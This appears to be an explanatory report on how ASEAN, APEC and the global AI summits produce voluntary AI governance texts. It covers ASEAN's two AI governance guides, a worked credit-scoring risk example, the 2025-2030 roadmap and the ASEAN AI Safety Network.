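# Regional standard-setting for AI governance in Asia and its relation to international AI safety agreements

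## What standards, regional bodies and AI summits are

AI governance is the rules, institutions and habits by which governments and companies try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Asian governments do much of this through their own laws and ministries. They do some of it together in regional bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), and since 2023 many have also taken part in a series of global AI summits. The regional bodies and the summits both produce joint texts, but few of these are binding.

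### Four kinds of instrument

A standard is a shared written rule or method for building, testing or managing AI. A technical standard is the strictest sort, with enough detail for an engineer or an auditor to check whether an organisation meets it. Two global bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write AI standards jointly, and regional or national standards bodies can then adopt the text as their own. The standards organisation of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab states, adopted ISO/IEC AI standards in January 2024, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), a survey by ITU, the UN agency for digital technology. A company has to follow an adopted standard only if a law requires it or a customer writes it into a contract.

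Voluntary guidance is looser and sets out what a responsible organisation should consider, usually without a test that the organisation could fail. ASEAN issued its guidance on AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and expanded it in January 2025 to cover generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A bank in Jakarta, for example, can choose whether to follow the guidance, and ASEAN has no inspectors to check.

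A political declaration records what governments agree about, but courts cannot enforce it. The declaration that the AI Impact Summit (2026) produced in New Delhi is a good example because it is carefully worded to make this status clear. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times in a few pages, and where it mentions a new platform or set of principles, the participants mostly "take note of" or "recognize" it rather than promise to use it. A declaration can still matter, since a minister who has endorsed one may find it awkward to argue the opposite a year later.

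Binding law, by contrast, imposes legal duties, as South Korea's AI Basic Act does on companies. The Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024, took effect in January 2026 and gives a ministry the power to investigate and fine them. Treaties are also binding law, but their duties fall first on states and reach companies only through what each state does at home.

Voluntary documents deserve attention partly because they can later become binding. A legislature can copy a paragraph of guidance into a statute, and a regulator can make a technical standard compulsory by referring to it in a single line of a regulation.

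### ASEAN and APEC

Five Southeast Asian states founded ASEAN in August 1967. The January 2026 reprint of its charter (ASEAN, 2007) lists eleven members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. The newest, Timor-Leste, joined in October 2025. The secretariat is in Jakarta. AI is mainly the responsibility of the digital ministers, who meet within ASEAN's economic branch. Beneath them are a standing group of senior officials and a council of telecommunications regulators.

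The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007), a binding treaty, sets out how ASEAN makes decisions. Ministers send reports and recommendations to a council for their branch, and the council reports to the ASEAN Summit, a twice-yearly meeting of heads of state or government that is separate from the global AI summits. Article 20 bases decisions on consultation and consensus, so in practice a text needs wording that no member objects to. If consensus fails, the leaders may decide how to reach a specific decision. For economic commitments, members may also use the "ASEAN Minus X" formula, which lets willing members go ahead and the rest join later. Using the formula itself requires consensus, so a reluctant government can stop the others from going ahead without it.

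Enforcement is even weaker. Members have agreed to take "all necessary measures", including domestic legislation, to carry out the Charter. Serious breaches go to the leaders for decision, and the article does not exclude the offending government from their meeting. The Secretary-General monitors whether members comply with the outcome of a dispute and reports to the same leaders, but cannot fine anyone. Non-interference in each other's internal affairs is among the Charter's founding principles. Economic agreements are a partial exception to this weak enforcement, because disputes over them go by default to a separate settlement procedure. An AI rule in an economic agreement therefore has a better route to enforcement than the same rule in a leaders' declaration.

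The Charter also commits members to "endeavour to develop common positions" in external relations. They have not fully done so on AI. Only five of the eleven (Cambodia, Indonesia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Singapore) are among the 89 endorsers listed in the copy of the New Delhi declaration that India's embassy in Belgrade has posted.

APEC is a broader and looser grouping than ASEAN. It began as an informal dialogue in 1989. APEC's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists 21 members: Australia, Brunei, Canada, Chile, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea, Peru, the Philippines, Russia, Singapore, Chinese Taipei, Thailand, the United States and Vietnam. APEC officially calls them "economies" because they deal with one another as economic entities, which allows Hong Kong and Taiwan to take part alongside China. Seven ASEAN members belong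 to APEC, but Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Timor-Leste do not. India belongs to neither group.

APEC's *How we work* describes a forum whose members make non-binding decisions by consensus, with equal weight for every view. Leaders meet once a year to set direction, and officials and experts in committees and working groups do most of the work in between. Central funding is about 5 million US dollars a year. APEC has no treaty obligations to enforce. It is attractive as a forum for AI governance because the United States and China are both members, and any text the leaders adopt needs the agreement of both.

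### Why Asia has no European Commission

Regional bodies are usually compared with the European Union. Its executive, the Commission, proposes laws, which bind every member once the member governments and an elected parliament pass them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 was passed this way. Friends of Europe's *If Asia wants its own EU* notes that a member state that breaks European law faces sanctions, usually fines. It adds that membership requires pooled sovereignty, meaning that a government accepts in advance that it may have to apply a rule it voted against. When the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd promoted a new body for the Asia-Pacific, he avoided any suggestion of pooled sovereignty, but there was still limited interest in new institutions.

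In a working paper for the Asian Development Bank, the political scientist Simon Hix argued that common market rules, such as minimum product standards or competition rules, are harder for governments to achieve than the removal of trade barriers. Governments can remove trade barriers by striking deals, two at a time or all together, and East Asia has a dense network of such deals. Common rules, in Hix's view, require governments to delegate the power to set the agenda and enforce the result to an independent body, which East Asian governments have resisted doing. Rules on AI look much more like product standards than like tariffs. If Hix is right, Asian governments should find it fairly easy to sign joint statements about AI and hard to agree on one set of rules.

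Stephan Haggard's *The Organizational Architecture of the Asia–Pacific* similarly described the region's institutions as having consensus decisions, "shallow" cooperation and little delegation to permanent secretariats. Haggard thought a change in voting rules unlikely and expected any deeper cooperation to come from small additions, such as independent sources of information or better dispute settlement. Both papers are more than a decade old, but ASEAN's rules have not changed since. Reprints of its charter show updates only to the annexes, not the articles.

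Governments in every region, including Europe, set up informal organisations when they want to cooperate with few resources and stay free to change course, so an Asian taste for informality is probably too simple an explanation for all this. Europe differs in also having a formal body with legislative power, which its members spent decades building.

### The summit process

The British government held the first global AI summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Ministers, company executives and researchers met to discuss the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records the main result, a declaration on the risks and opportunities of AI and the need for joint action on safety. Leaders from 28 countries and the EU signed it, according to *The AI Seoul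 Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online and partly in Seoul. The hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, and governments adopted the Seoul Declaration. Ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to link their safety institutes in a network, and sixteen AI developers signed voluntary safety commitments. As at Bletchley, the organisers invited China to the ministerial meeting only.

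France held the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. French officials had told CSIS that safety would be one topic among five. The summit again produced a joint statement.

India hosted the fourth AI summit, called the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It focused on access to AI and its use for development. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that 88 countries and international organisations backed the summit's declaration, including the United States and China, while CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* puts the number at more than 90. Fortune judged the week strong on investment but "thinner on binding commitments".

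Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. The United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, Swissinfo reports. The series has had no permanent secretariat so far. Each host sets its own theme, which partly explains why the summits began with the dangers of frontier models but were mostly about access and growth by the fourth round.

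### No global AI safety treaty exists

When officials and journalists speak of international AI safety agreements, they mean the government declarations and voluntary company commitments described above. None of these is a treaty. As of early December 2026 there is no global treaty on AI safety, and recent news gives little sign that one is close. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that in late November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Days earlier, UN talks on AI-powered weapons had ended with a plan for more talks and no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

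The nearest thing to an exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The convention is open to countries outside Europe and had 21 signatories by June 2026, but a signature only signals an intention to join. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the EU as the only party to have ratified it and gives no date of entry into force. Japan is the only signatory from East or Southeast Asia. The convention's purpose is to keep the use of AI consistent with people's rights, which is a narrower subject than someone worried about frontier models might expect.

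The UN's own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on anything of substance. The first round ended in an 18-page summary by the two co-chairs. The second is supposed to work towards "common understandings", which would still be far from law.

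### How a regional norm can relate to a global agreement

Because regional and global texts are both voluntary, they are seldom legally connected. Their connection can be seen in their wording, timing and participants. A regional text may simply copy a global one. The Gulf states' adoption of ISO/IEC standards is about the clearest example, though these are technical standards, not summit declarations. Copying adds no new ideas, but it gives a local institution ownership of the text and a reason to teach people how to use it.

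Regions can also influence global meetings by supplying material that those meetings take up. Summit hosts are in the best position to do this, and two of the four so far have been Asian. South Korea widened the agenda in 2024, and India arranged the 2026 declaration around seven "Chakras", or pillars, and quoted Sanskrit maxims in it. Both were national rather than regional contributions. Showing regional influence requires a regional text or meeting whose content later appeared at the global level.

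Adaptation lies between the two. A region keeps the purpose of a global text but changes the content to fit local law, languages or budgets. The New Delhi declaration invites this, since one of the platforms it mentions offers tools and benchmarks that "all can access and adapt to their contexts". Adaptation is hard to prove, because two texts may resemble each other only because both draw on a third. An obvious candidate for that third text is the AI recommendations of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The G20 group of large economies endorsed those recommendations in June 2019, according to ITU, more than four years before Bletchley.

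Finally, a regional initiative can compete with a global one by offering governments a different text to endorse or a different organisation to join. The most likely example is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which began work in Shanghai in July 2026. Governments need not choose between the two, because they can endorse two non-binding texts without breaking either. China, for example, endorsed the New Delhi declaration five months before WAICO opened. The initiatives compete to have ministers attend their meetings and companies build products to meet their tests.

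## How ASEAN writes shared AI guidance

ASEAN has published two guides on AI governance. ASEAN (2024), the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, covers traditional AI, the field's term for systems that predict, recommend or classify. ASEAN (2025), the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI*, covers generative AI. A third document, the Responsible AI Roadmap, proposes steps that members could take by 2030. All three are voluntary. Singapore led the drafting of the first guide and chairs the group that drafted the second, and much of the content of both comes from Singapore's national frameworks.

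### From draft to adoption

The idea for the first guide came from the ASEAN Digital Masterplan 2025, a regional plan for digital services, which suggested a policy on best practice in AI governance. In February 2023 the digital ministers agreed that the region needed such a guide. Officials were drafting it by June, according to Reuters' *South-East Asia to set 'guardrails' on AI with new governance code* (2023). Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for digital industry and media, led the work and consulted the other member states, companies and ASEAN's "dialogue partners", the outside governments with which ASEAN has formal relations. The ministers endorsed the guide in Singapore on 2 February 2024.

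ASEAN had a standing group to draft its second guide. The first guide had recommended creating one and suggested generative AI as its first project. Senior officials and telecommunications regulators set up the Working Group on AI Governance at a retreat in Phnom Penh in March 2024, according to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*. IMDA chairs the group. The group reviewed existing laws and frameworks, consulted the member states and took advice from specialists at the consulting firm Accenture. Governments contributed national case studies.

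The working group submits its drafts first to the ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting (ADGSOM), which it advises, and then to the ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN), which gives political endorsement. ASEAN released the expanded guide on 17 January 2025, ten months after the working group began. That month the ministers also expanded the group's role from governance to coordinating all of ASEAN's AI initiatives.

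Neither guide describes a vote. ASEAN's general rule of consensus applies, so any of the ten governments that were members at the time could have held up either text. Outsiders can influence a draft but cannot veto it. IMDA lists the United States, China, the EU, Microsoft and Google among the group's partners. The group met in June 2025 alongside a Microsoft seminar, and in September alongside a training programme run with Google. IMDA cannot overrule another government, but drafting the text gives it an advantage. It helps choose the structure, and the other governments can get a sentence softened more easily than they can propose a new structure.

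Adopting the guides creates no legal obligations for members. Both guides end with almost the same clause, which recommends that members apply the contents voluntarily and leaves national laws unchanged. A government does not have to copy the guide into its own rules, report on what it has done or explain why it has done nothing. Companies must still obey national law. The 2024 guide lists data-protection laws or decrees in six member states, and these apply to AI systems regardless of ASEAN's guidance.

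### What ASEAN asks of a company

The 2024 guide is mainly for organisations that build AI systems ("developers") or use them ("deployers"), in commercial settings. It rests on seven principles.

| Principle | What a company should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when it uses AI, and explain decisions in terms they can follow |
| Fairness and equity | Test regularly for bias and correct what it finds |
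| Security and safety | Assess risks before launch and guard against attacks, such as tampering with training data |
| Human-centricity | Design for the user's benefit and avoid tricks that steer people into bad choices |
| Privacy and data governance | Collect only the personal data it needs, with consent or another legal basis |
| Accountability and integrity | Make named people responsible for the system, and record and correct its errors |
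| Robustness and reliability | Test the system on unexpected inputs and check that results are consistent |

Few companies would object to these principles. ASEAN's practical advice covers internal governance, the degree of human involvement, operations, and communication with the people affected. For governance, a company might set up an ethics board with lawyers, engineers and outside advisers, although ASEAN accepts that this would be too much for a small firm. The advice on operations runs from defining the problem to monitoring the system after launch. The company should assess risks before it collects any data, keep separate datasets for training and testing, and watch for a drop in performance as real-world conditions diverge from the training data. It should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI and give them a way to complain.

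Many of these requests allow exceptions. If a model is too complex to explain, the company may explain the effect of the model's decisions instead. A bank need not reveal how its fraud detection works, because criminals could use the explanation to evade it. These exceptions are sensible, but they make it hard to say that a particular company has failed to follow the guide.

An annex turns the advice into a questionnaire of 39 questions, each with suggestions beside it and a blank space for the answer. Some suggestions are detailed, such as one suggesting that a company could check whether its data represent the population by comparing them with official statistics. For the questions on whether a dataset is up to date and whether it is relevant, the suggestions column contains only "N.A." The questionnaire has no pass mark, and companies don't have to show their answers to anyone outside.

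### How risk decides the role of humans

The most distinctive part of the guide is a method for deciding how much control a person should keep over an AI system. The company rates how likely the system is to harm people and how severe the harm would be, each on a scale from low to high, which gives a grid of four boxes. The company has to define harm for its own sector. Relevant factors include the effects on people's livelihoods and privacy, and whether the damage is reversible.

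A system with low severity and low probability counts as minimal risk and can run with little human intervention. One with high severity "and/or" high probability counts as high risk, and people should control it closely. For medium-risk systems, the right level of control depends on the system and the industry. Read strictly, these definitions leave no room for medium risk, because minimal risk fills one of the grid's four boxes and high risk fills the other three.

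The company then chooses between three arrangements:

- Human-in-the-loop: the system only recommends and a person decides, as when a doctor uses an AI prediction to help make a diagnosis.
- Human-over-the-loop: the system acts while a person watches and can step in, as with a driver supervising a partly self-driving car.
- Human-out-of-the-loop: the system acts with no human override, as when an online shop recommends products.

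ASEAN generally recommends human-in-the-loop oversight where harm is both severe and likely. For harm that is severe but unlikely, it asks for close human control without saying which form of oversight provides it. Companies may also consider whether human involvement is feasible, since a person cannot, for example, approve each trade in a high-speed financial market.

### A credit-scoring model, worked through

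ASEAN mentions credit scoring as a use of AI that could entrench discrimination, but does not grade its risk. Suppose that a bank in Jakarta wants to use a model to decide on loans to small traders. In a year, 100,000 traders who would have repaid apply for a loan, and the model wrongly rejects 3,000 of them, or 3 per cent. (The figures are invented for the example.)

The bank first assesses severity, which it rates as high. A trader who cannot buy stock may lose the business, so the effect on livelihoods is serious. The trader could apply elsewhere, which makes the harm partly reversible, but other lenders may use similar data and reach the same decision.

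Probability is harder to rate, because the guide sets no threshold and an overall error rate of 3 per cent can include large differences between groups. Suppose that 20,000 of the traders live in rural districts and the bank trained its model mostly on city customers. If the model wrongly rejects 1,800 of the rural traders (9 per cent) and 1,200 of the 80,000 city traders (1.5 per cent), a rural trader is six times as likely to be wrongly rejected. Since ASEAN asks companies to test results across groups and to give special consideration to marginalised people, the bank has good reason to rate probability as high too.

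High severity and high probability point to human-in-the-loop, so a loan officer should make each decision, with the score as one input among several. That protects applicants only if the officer checks the score carefully. ASEAN warns of automation bias, in which people approve a system's output from habit because it is usually right. The bank would also have to look for proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. It would have to give rejected traders a reason and a way to request a review. The guide's example of such a reason is "you would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower".

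A second bank, with the same model and customers, might look only at the average error and rate the harm unlikely. Its system would still be high risk because the severity is high, but the bank could choose human-over-the-loop, in which the model decides and an officer monitors the results. An instalment plan for a cheap phone might be low on both scales and need no officer. Both banks could honestly say they had followed the guide, although only the first has a person decide each trader's loan. The guide can therefore do only so much to make practice consistent across ASEAN. Companies would answer the same questions, but a regulator in Manila reading a Jakarta bank's completed questionnaire would still have to ask how the bank chose its ratings.

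### What the generative AI guide adds

The expanded guide is for a different audience, policymakers at the ASEAN level, and expressly leaves out recommendations to national governments. It begins with six risks that the first guide named: convincing mistakes, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of private data, and bias. It then suggests what ASEAN could do in each of nine policy areas.

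Several of ASEAN's suggestions would fill gaps that the credit-scoring example exposes. ASEAN proposes regional benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, that reflect Southeast Asian languages and cultures, and a shared list of preferred testing tools. It suggests a common understanding of what counts as an AI incident, so that countries classify the same kind of failure in the same way. It also suggests a framework for dividing responsibility between the company that builds a model, the cloud provider that hosts it and the business that uses it, modelled on existing arrangements in cloud computing. Other suggestions include labels for AI-generated content, rewards for people who find security flaws, and open datasets in regional languages.

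All of these appear under the heading "Areas for ASEAN to explore", without a deadline or a budget. The suggestion that safety institutes and similar bodies should talk to one another may have led to the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE), which ASEAN's leaders created in October 2025.

The expanded guide also covers frontier risks, the main concern at Bletchley, but treats them as matters for future consideration. These risks include AI helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, loss of human control, and self-improving systems that pursue goals harmful to people. The guide reports a broad consensus that the technology of the time could not pose a risk of loss of control. That judgement is nearly two years old, and claims about what AI cannot do need checking far more often than principles such as fairness.

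The guide's four case studies vary in how much they show about governance. Two describe language models for Vietnamese and Thai, which are useful for access to AI but show little about how to control it. The third is Project Moonshot, a free testing toolkit from Singapore that combines standard tests with automated attempts to provoke bad answers. The fourth is Accenture's internal programme for responsible AI. Accenture's specialists also advised on the text, and the guide's estimate of the economic value of generative AI comes from the company. A seller of AI services therefore had a considerable part in the guide's advice, though that does not make the advice wrong.

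### What the roadmap schedules

Two consultancies, Access Partnership and DAI, produced ASEAN's *Responsible AI Roadmap (2025-2030)* with funding from the US Agency for International Development (USAID). The roadmap recommends joint steps for ASEAN as a whole and separate steps for countries at three levels of readiness. "Emerging" countries should write a national AI strategy and name an agency to carry it out. "Promising" countries might set up a sandbox, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision. "Advanced" countries should adapt their existing rules to new kinds of AI.

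Countries score themselves on 40 questions, ten in each of four areas, with up to three points per question. A total of 0 to 10 in an area is rated emerging, 11 to 20 promising and 21 to 30 advanced, so a country may be advanced in its laws but emerging in its skills. The consultants published no scores and wrote that their aim was not to rank or compare the members.

They did publish a tentative timetable for putting the roadmap into practice.

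| Year | Planned steps |
|---|---|
| 2024, second half | Write a concept note on implementation |
| 2025 | Score the member states, study practice abroad and hold a two-day workshop |
| 2026 | Estimate the economic benefits of responsible AI and prepare an implementation plan |
| 2027 | Draft a report on the needs of each member state |
| 2028 | Support national work and hold regular meetings on progress |
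| 2029 | Assess the results and outline the next roadmap |

The roadmap describes its overall timeframe as neither an obligation nor a constraint. The steps in the table depended on a partnership programme between ASEAN and USAID due to run until the end of 2029. The US government closed USAID in July 2025, a year into the timetable, which lists no other funder.

### The debt to Singapore

Singapore published the second edition of its Model AI Governance Framework in January 2020, four years before the ASEAN guide. Both documents have the same four parts with the same headings, from internal governance to communication with stakeholders. They also share the scales of probability and severity and the three levels of human involvement. ASEAN acknowledges that it adapted its 39-question annex from the self-assessment guide that accompanies Singapore's framework. Three of the ASEAN guide's six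 case studies are Singaporean. One of them covers the health technology company UCARE.AI, which had aligned its practices with Singapore's framework, so the case illustrates that framework more than ASEAN's.

The second guide draws just as clearly on Singapore's work. It covers the same nine policy areas, in the same order, as the Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, which Singapore published in 2024. Most of the regional additions are in the proposals under each heading, such as tests in local languages.

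The guide also resembles the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both are voluntary, cover an AI system's whole life and assess risk by the likelihood and size of a harm. ASEAN refers companies to NIST's playbook for ways to reduce risk and takes some of its categories of bias from a NIST paper. But NIST issued its framework in 2023, so it cannot be the source of anything ASEAN took from Singapore's 2020 text. Some of the resemblance probably comes from older sources, such as the OECD's recommendations on AI, which ASEAN also cites.

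The second guide's reference list includes the EU's AI Act, the Seoul Declaration, Chinese government statements on AI governance and several NIST documents, but the guide is organised under Singapore's headings. Starting from a tested text was a reasonable choice for a small group of officials with less than a year to write. As a result, companies already following Singapore's framework have little to change, while countries with fewer specialists receive advice that Singapore first wrote for its own firms and regulators.

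### Who uses the guides

ASEAN itself has followed the 2024 guide fairly closely. The guide recommended that the region set up a working group, adapt the guidance for generative AI, and compile a compendium of case studies. ASEAN set up the group within two months and published the adaptation within a year. Progress on the compendium has been slower. The two guides contain ten case studies between them, and the roadmap was still proposing a regional collection in mid-2024.

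It is harder to establish whether national governments use the guide, but one sign comes from Cambodia. Open Development Myanmar, an online data library, lists the expanded guide under ASEAN (2025) and links to a Khmer version on a Cambodian government website. A translation lets more officials use the guide, but it does not show that a ministry changed a policy because of it.

The evidence from companies has a similar weakness. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, describes its AI principles as aligned with ASEAN's, and Gojek, an Indonesian delivery and payments company, describes how it tests models before launch. Both accounts were published in the 2024 guide itself, so the practices they describe cannot be a result of it. The ASEAN Magazine's *A Business-friendly ASEAN Guide for AI Ethics and Governance* reports that 80 per cent of surveyed businesses in the region were in the early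 stages of adopting AI. That figure measures demand for AI, and perhaps the need for guidance, but not uptake of the guide. A survey of uptake would have to ask whether a company had filled in the questionnaire or changed a product after doing so.

Only four months after the ministers endorsed the guide, *From paper to practice* (Fong 2024), a study from the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, addressed the problem of how to use it.

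### Is voluntary guidance enough?

Supporters of the voluntary approach point to the differences between ASEAN's members. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* credits policymakers with recognising that countries vary in digital readiness, systems of government and institutional capacity. The council represents companies that would bear the cost of stricter rules, but its point does not depend on that interest. A binding duty to audit high-risk systems would work only if each country had auditors and a regulator able to understand their reports. The roadmap's lowest level of readiness is for countries that may not yet have a national AI strategy. The roadmap also reports, from talks with experts in the region, that top-down approaches seldom deliver results in ASEAN.

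The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *ASEAN Issues Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* contrasts ASEAN's voluntary advice with the EU's AI Act, which has compliance obligations and ways to enforce them. Critics can argue from this contrast that guidance nobody checks will have no effect on a company that finds it inconvenient. The roadmap partly supports this argument. It reports that governments in the region often lack coordination or give their AI agencies unclear mandates, and that responsible AI tends to rank below projects that attract investors. It calls implementation "a most formidable challenge", but it also offers help with implementation, which was a commercial reason to stress the difficulty.

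The record so far supports the first half of the case for voluntary guidance. Ten very different governments agreed on a shared text twice in less than a year, which would have been unlikely if the text had been binding. But their agreement is limited evidence of unity, because a government gives up very little by endorsing advice it can ignore. Whether the guidance changes what companies do matters more, and this can't be determined from a translation and some case studies that predate the guide's publication.

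The critics' strongest argument is about how ASEAN reviews its guidance. ASEAN calls the 2024 guide a "living document" that its committees should reassess periodically, but doesn't say how often. The expanded guide was a quick and useful response to new technology, but it left the earlier text in force and did not examine whether anyone had used that text. The roadmap proposes a cycle of reviews and a second edition, but doesn't specify the length of its short, medium and long terms. It cites a much firmer example of good practice, Canada's 2019 directive on automated decisions, which originally required a review every six months. The Canadian government has since lengthened the interval to two years.

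Governments could carry out such a review without binding rules for companies. Each could publish a page a year on whether its ministries had used the guide, which companies had tried it and what had gone wrong. This would cost little and let the poorer members move at their own pace. It might still meet resistance, because a public record makes it easy to compare governments, which the roadmap deliberately avoids.

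## The ASEAN AI Safety Network and the digital economy agreement

ASEAN's guides have no organisation to promote them and no treaty to make governments act on them. ASEAN has tried to create both. In October 2025 its leaders announced the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE), and on 14 November 2026 its members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila. The network is voluntary and does not appear to have opened by early December 2026. DEFA is legally binding, but official descriptions suggest that on AI it mostly commits members to cooperate.

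### What the leaders agreed to create

The *Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network* (ASEAN, 2025) dates from the leaders' summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. It begins with the governments' shared interest in AI's potential and in "mitigating its associated risks". These risks are mostly problems that Southeast Asian officials already face. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and member states' uneven technical capacity. The list omits loss of control over frontier models, a main concern at Bletchley.

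The network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research, bring different disciplines together and help governments develop safeguards. It is voluntary and non-binding, and it must respect national sovereignty, so governments can ignore its advice just as they can ignore the guides. It also cannot require a company to hand over a model for testing or a ministry to report an accident.

The leaders left their digital ministers to decide how the network would operate and to find what CADE calls a "sustainable funding model". Malaysia, which had proposed the network, was to bring them a formal plan. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) describes a secretariat in Malaysia to run the network and a governing council of senior ASEAN officials to direct it. The secretariat would coordinate programmes and activities, according to Bernama's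 *ASEAN AI Safety Network Regional HQ To Be Established In Kuala Lumpur*. The declaration also names civil society, universities and companies as partners, but they would have no direct say in decisions because only officials would sit on the council.

ASEAN already had a body for AI policy, the Working Group on AI Governance, which Singapore's IMDA chairs. Under the declaration, the network supports that group and the senior officials above it. ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), which the digital ministers adopted on 16 January, confirmed that the network ranks below the working group. As Digital Policy Alert's *Hanoi Digital Declaration (6th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting) including Artificial Intelligence commitments* summarises it, the working group leads on harmonising policy and on joint safety efforts, while the network is one of several channels for cooperation. Singapore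 would keep the lead on policy, and Malaysia would host the safety secretariat. This division of labour could be sensible, but specific tasks still have to be assigned. For example, the expanded guide suggested a common understanding of what counts as an AI incident, and either body could reasonably take on that work.

### A missed opening date

In August 2025, while officials were still drafting the declaration, ASEAN Secretary-General Kao Kim Hourn said the network would likely be formally established in early 2026. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, Kao (2025) credited Malaysia with leading the work. In December, the business council also said the network would be established in early 2026 if the digital ministers first endorsed Malaysia's plan.

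The ministers met in Hanoi on 15 and 16 January 2026. The next day Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that they had endorsed the declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, as Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) reported. The heads of government had already adopted the declaration three months earlier, but the plan for running and paying for the network was still undecided.

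ASEAN (2026), the ministers' joint statement, is more reserved than Gobind was. It affirms a "strong commitment" to making the network operational, but mentions no Malaysian proposal, governing council, secretariat or budget. It is quite specific about other institutions, welcoming new terms of reference for ASEAN's digital centre and digital fund and endorsing 17 projects for the year. The ministers probably backed the idea of the network without settling the details.

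Official statements differ on whether the network has been established. The January statement calls it "newly established" in a passage about working with the World Bank. On 24 May, however, Kao (2026), in *Opening Remarks, China-ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Center*, told an audience in Beijing that ASEAN would establish it late in the year. On 18 July, Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, again promised that it would be formally established before the end of 2026. Presumably the ministers were counting from the leaders' declaration, and Kao from the day a working organisation would open. As of early December, the organisation does not seem to have opened, and ASEAN does not seem to have published a budget or staff numbers for it. If it has not opened by the end of the year, the digital ministers can take the matter up when they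 meet in Bandar Seri Begawan, Brunei, in January 2027.

A delay of less than a year would be ordinary for an intergovernmental body. Funding is a more serious problem, because each obvious source has a drawback. Under the ASEAN Charter, members pay equal shares of the budget of the main secretariat in Jakarta, which tends to limit spending to what the poorest members can afford. Malaysia could pay as host, but other governments might then see the network as a Malaysian project. *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*, a press release from the Malaysian government agency MyDIGITAL, already calls the network a key legacy of Malaysia's year as ASEAN chair. Outside partners could contribute too, though the closure of USAID left ASEAN's AI roadmap without its only listed funder. ASEAN's own digital fund pays for projects, such as a recent dialogue on AI between governments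 and companies, so it might cover a training course but is poorly suited to paying permanent staff.

### Could the network test a model?

In his May speech, Kao said the network would help "test AI model compliance" by supporting cooperation on regulatory sandboxes. This is the closest ASEAN has come to describing a testing role, as the functions in the declaration are all forms of coordination.

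Compliance testing checks whether a product follows a rule, such as one requiring a hospital's chatbot to tell patients that they are talking to a machine. AI safety institutes also test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or evade the developer's monitoring. These tests require specialists, a lot of computing power and access to the model, preferably before its release. Developers mostly grant access by agreement, and a new secretariat in Kuala Lumpur would have little to offer them in return.

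Compliance testing is much more realistic for a small organisation because national regulators could do most of the testing. Suppose that Thailand tests a medical chatbot in a sandbox by asking it 400 questions in Thai, and the chatbot recommends a harmful dose in 12 answers, or 3 per cent. Vietnam then asks the same questions in Vietnamese and gets 40 harmful answers, or 10 per cent. Comparing the results would show both governments that the chatbot is much less safe in Vietnamese than in Thai, which neither could learn from its own test alone. The network's staff would not have to run the model, but they would need to get the two regulators to agree on the questions, on what counts as harmful and on whether to share the results. Because the network is voluntary, either regulator could refuse at any stage.

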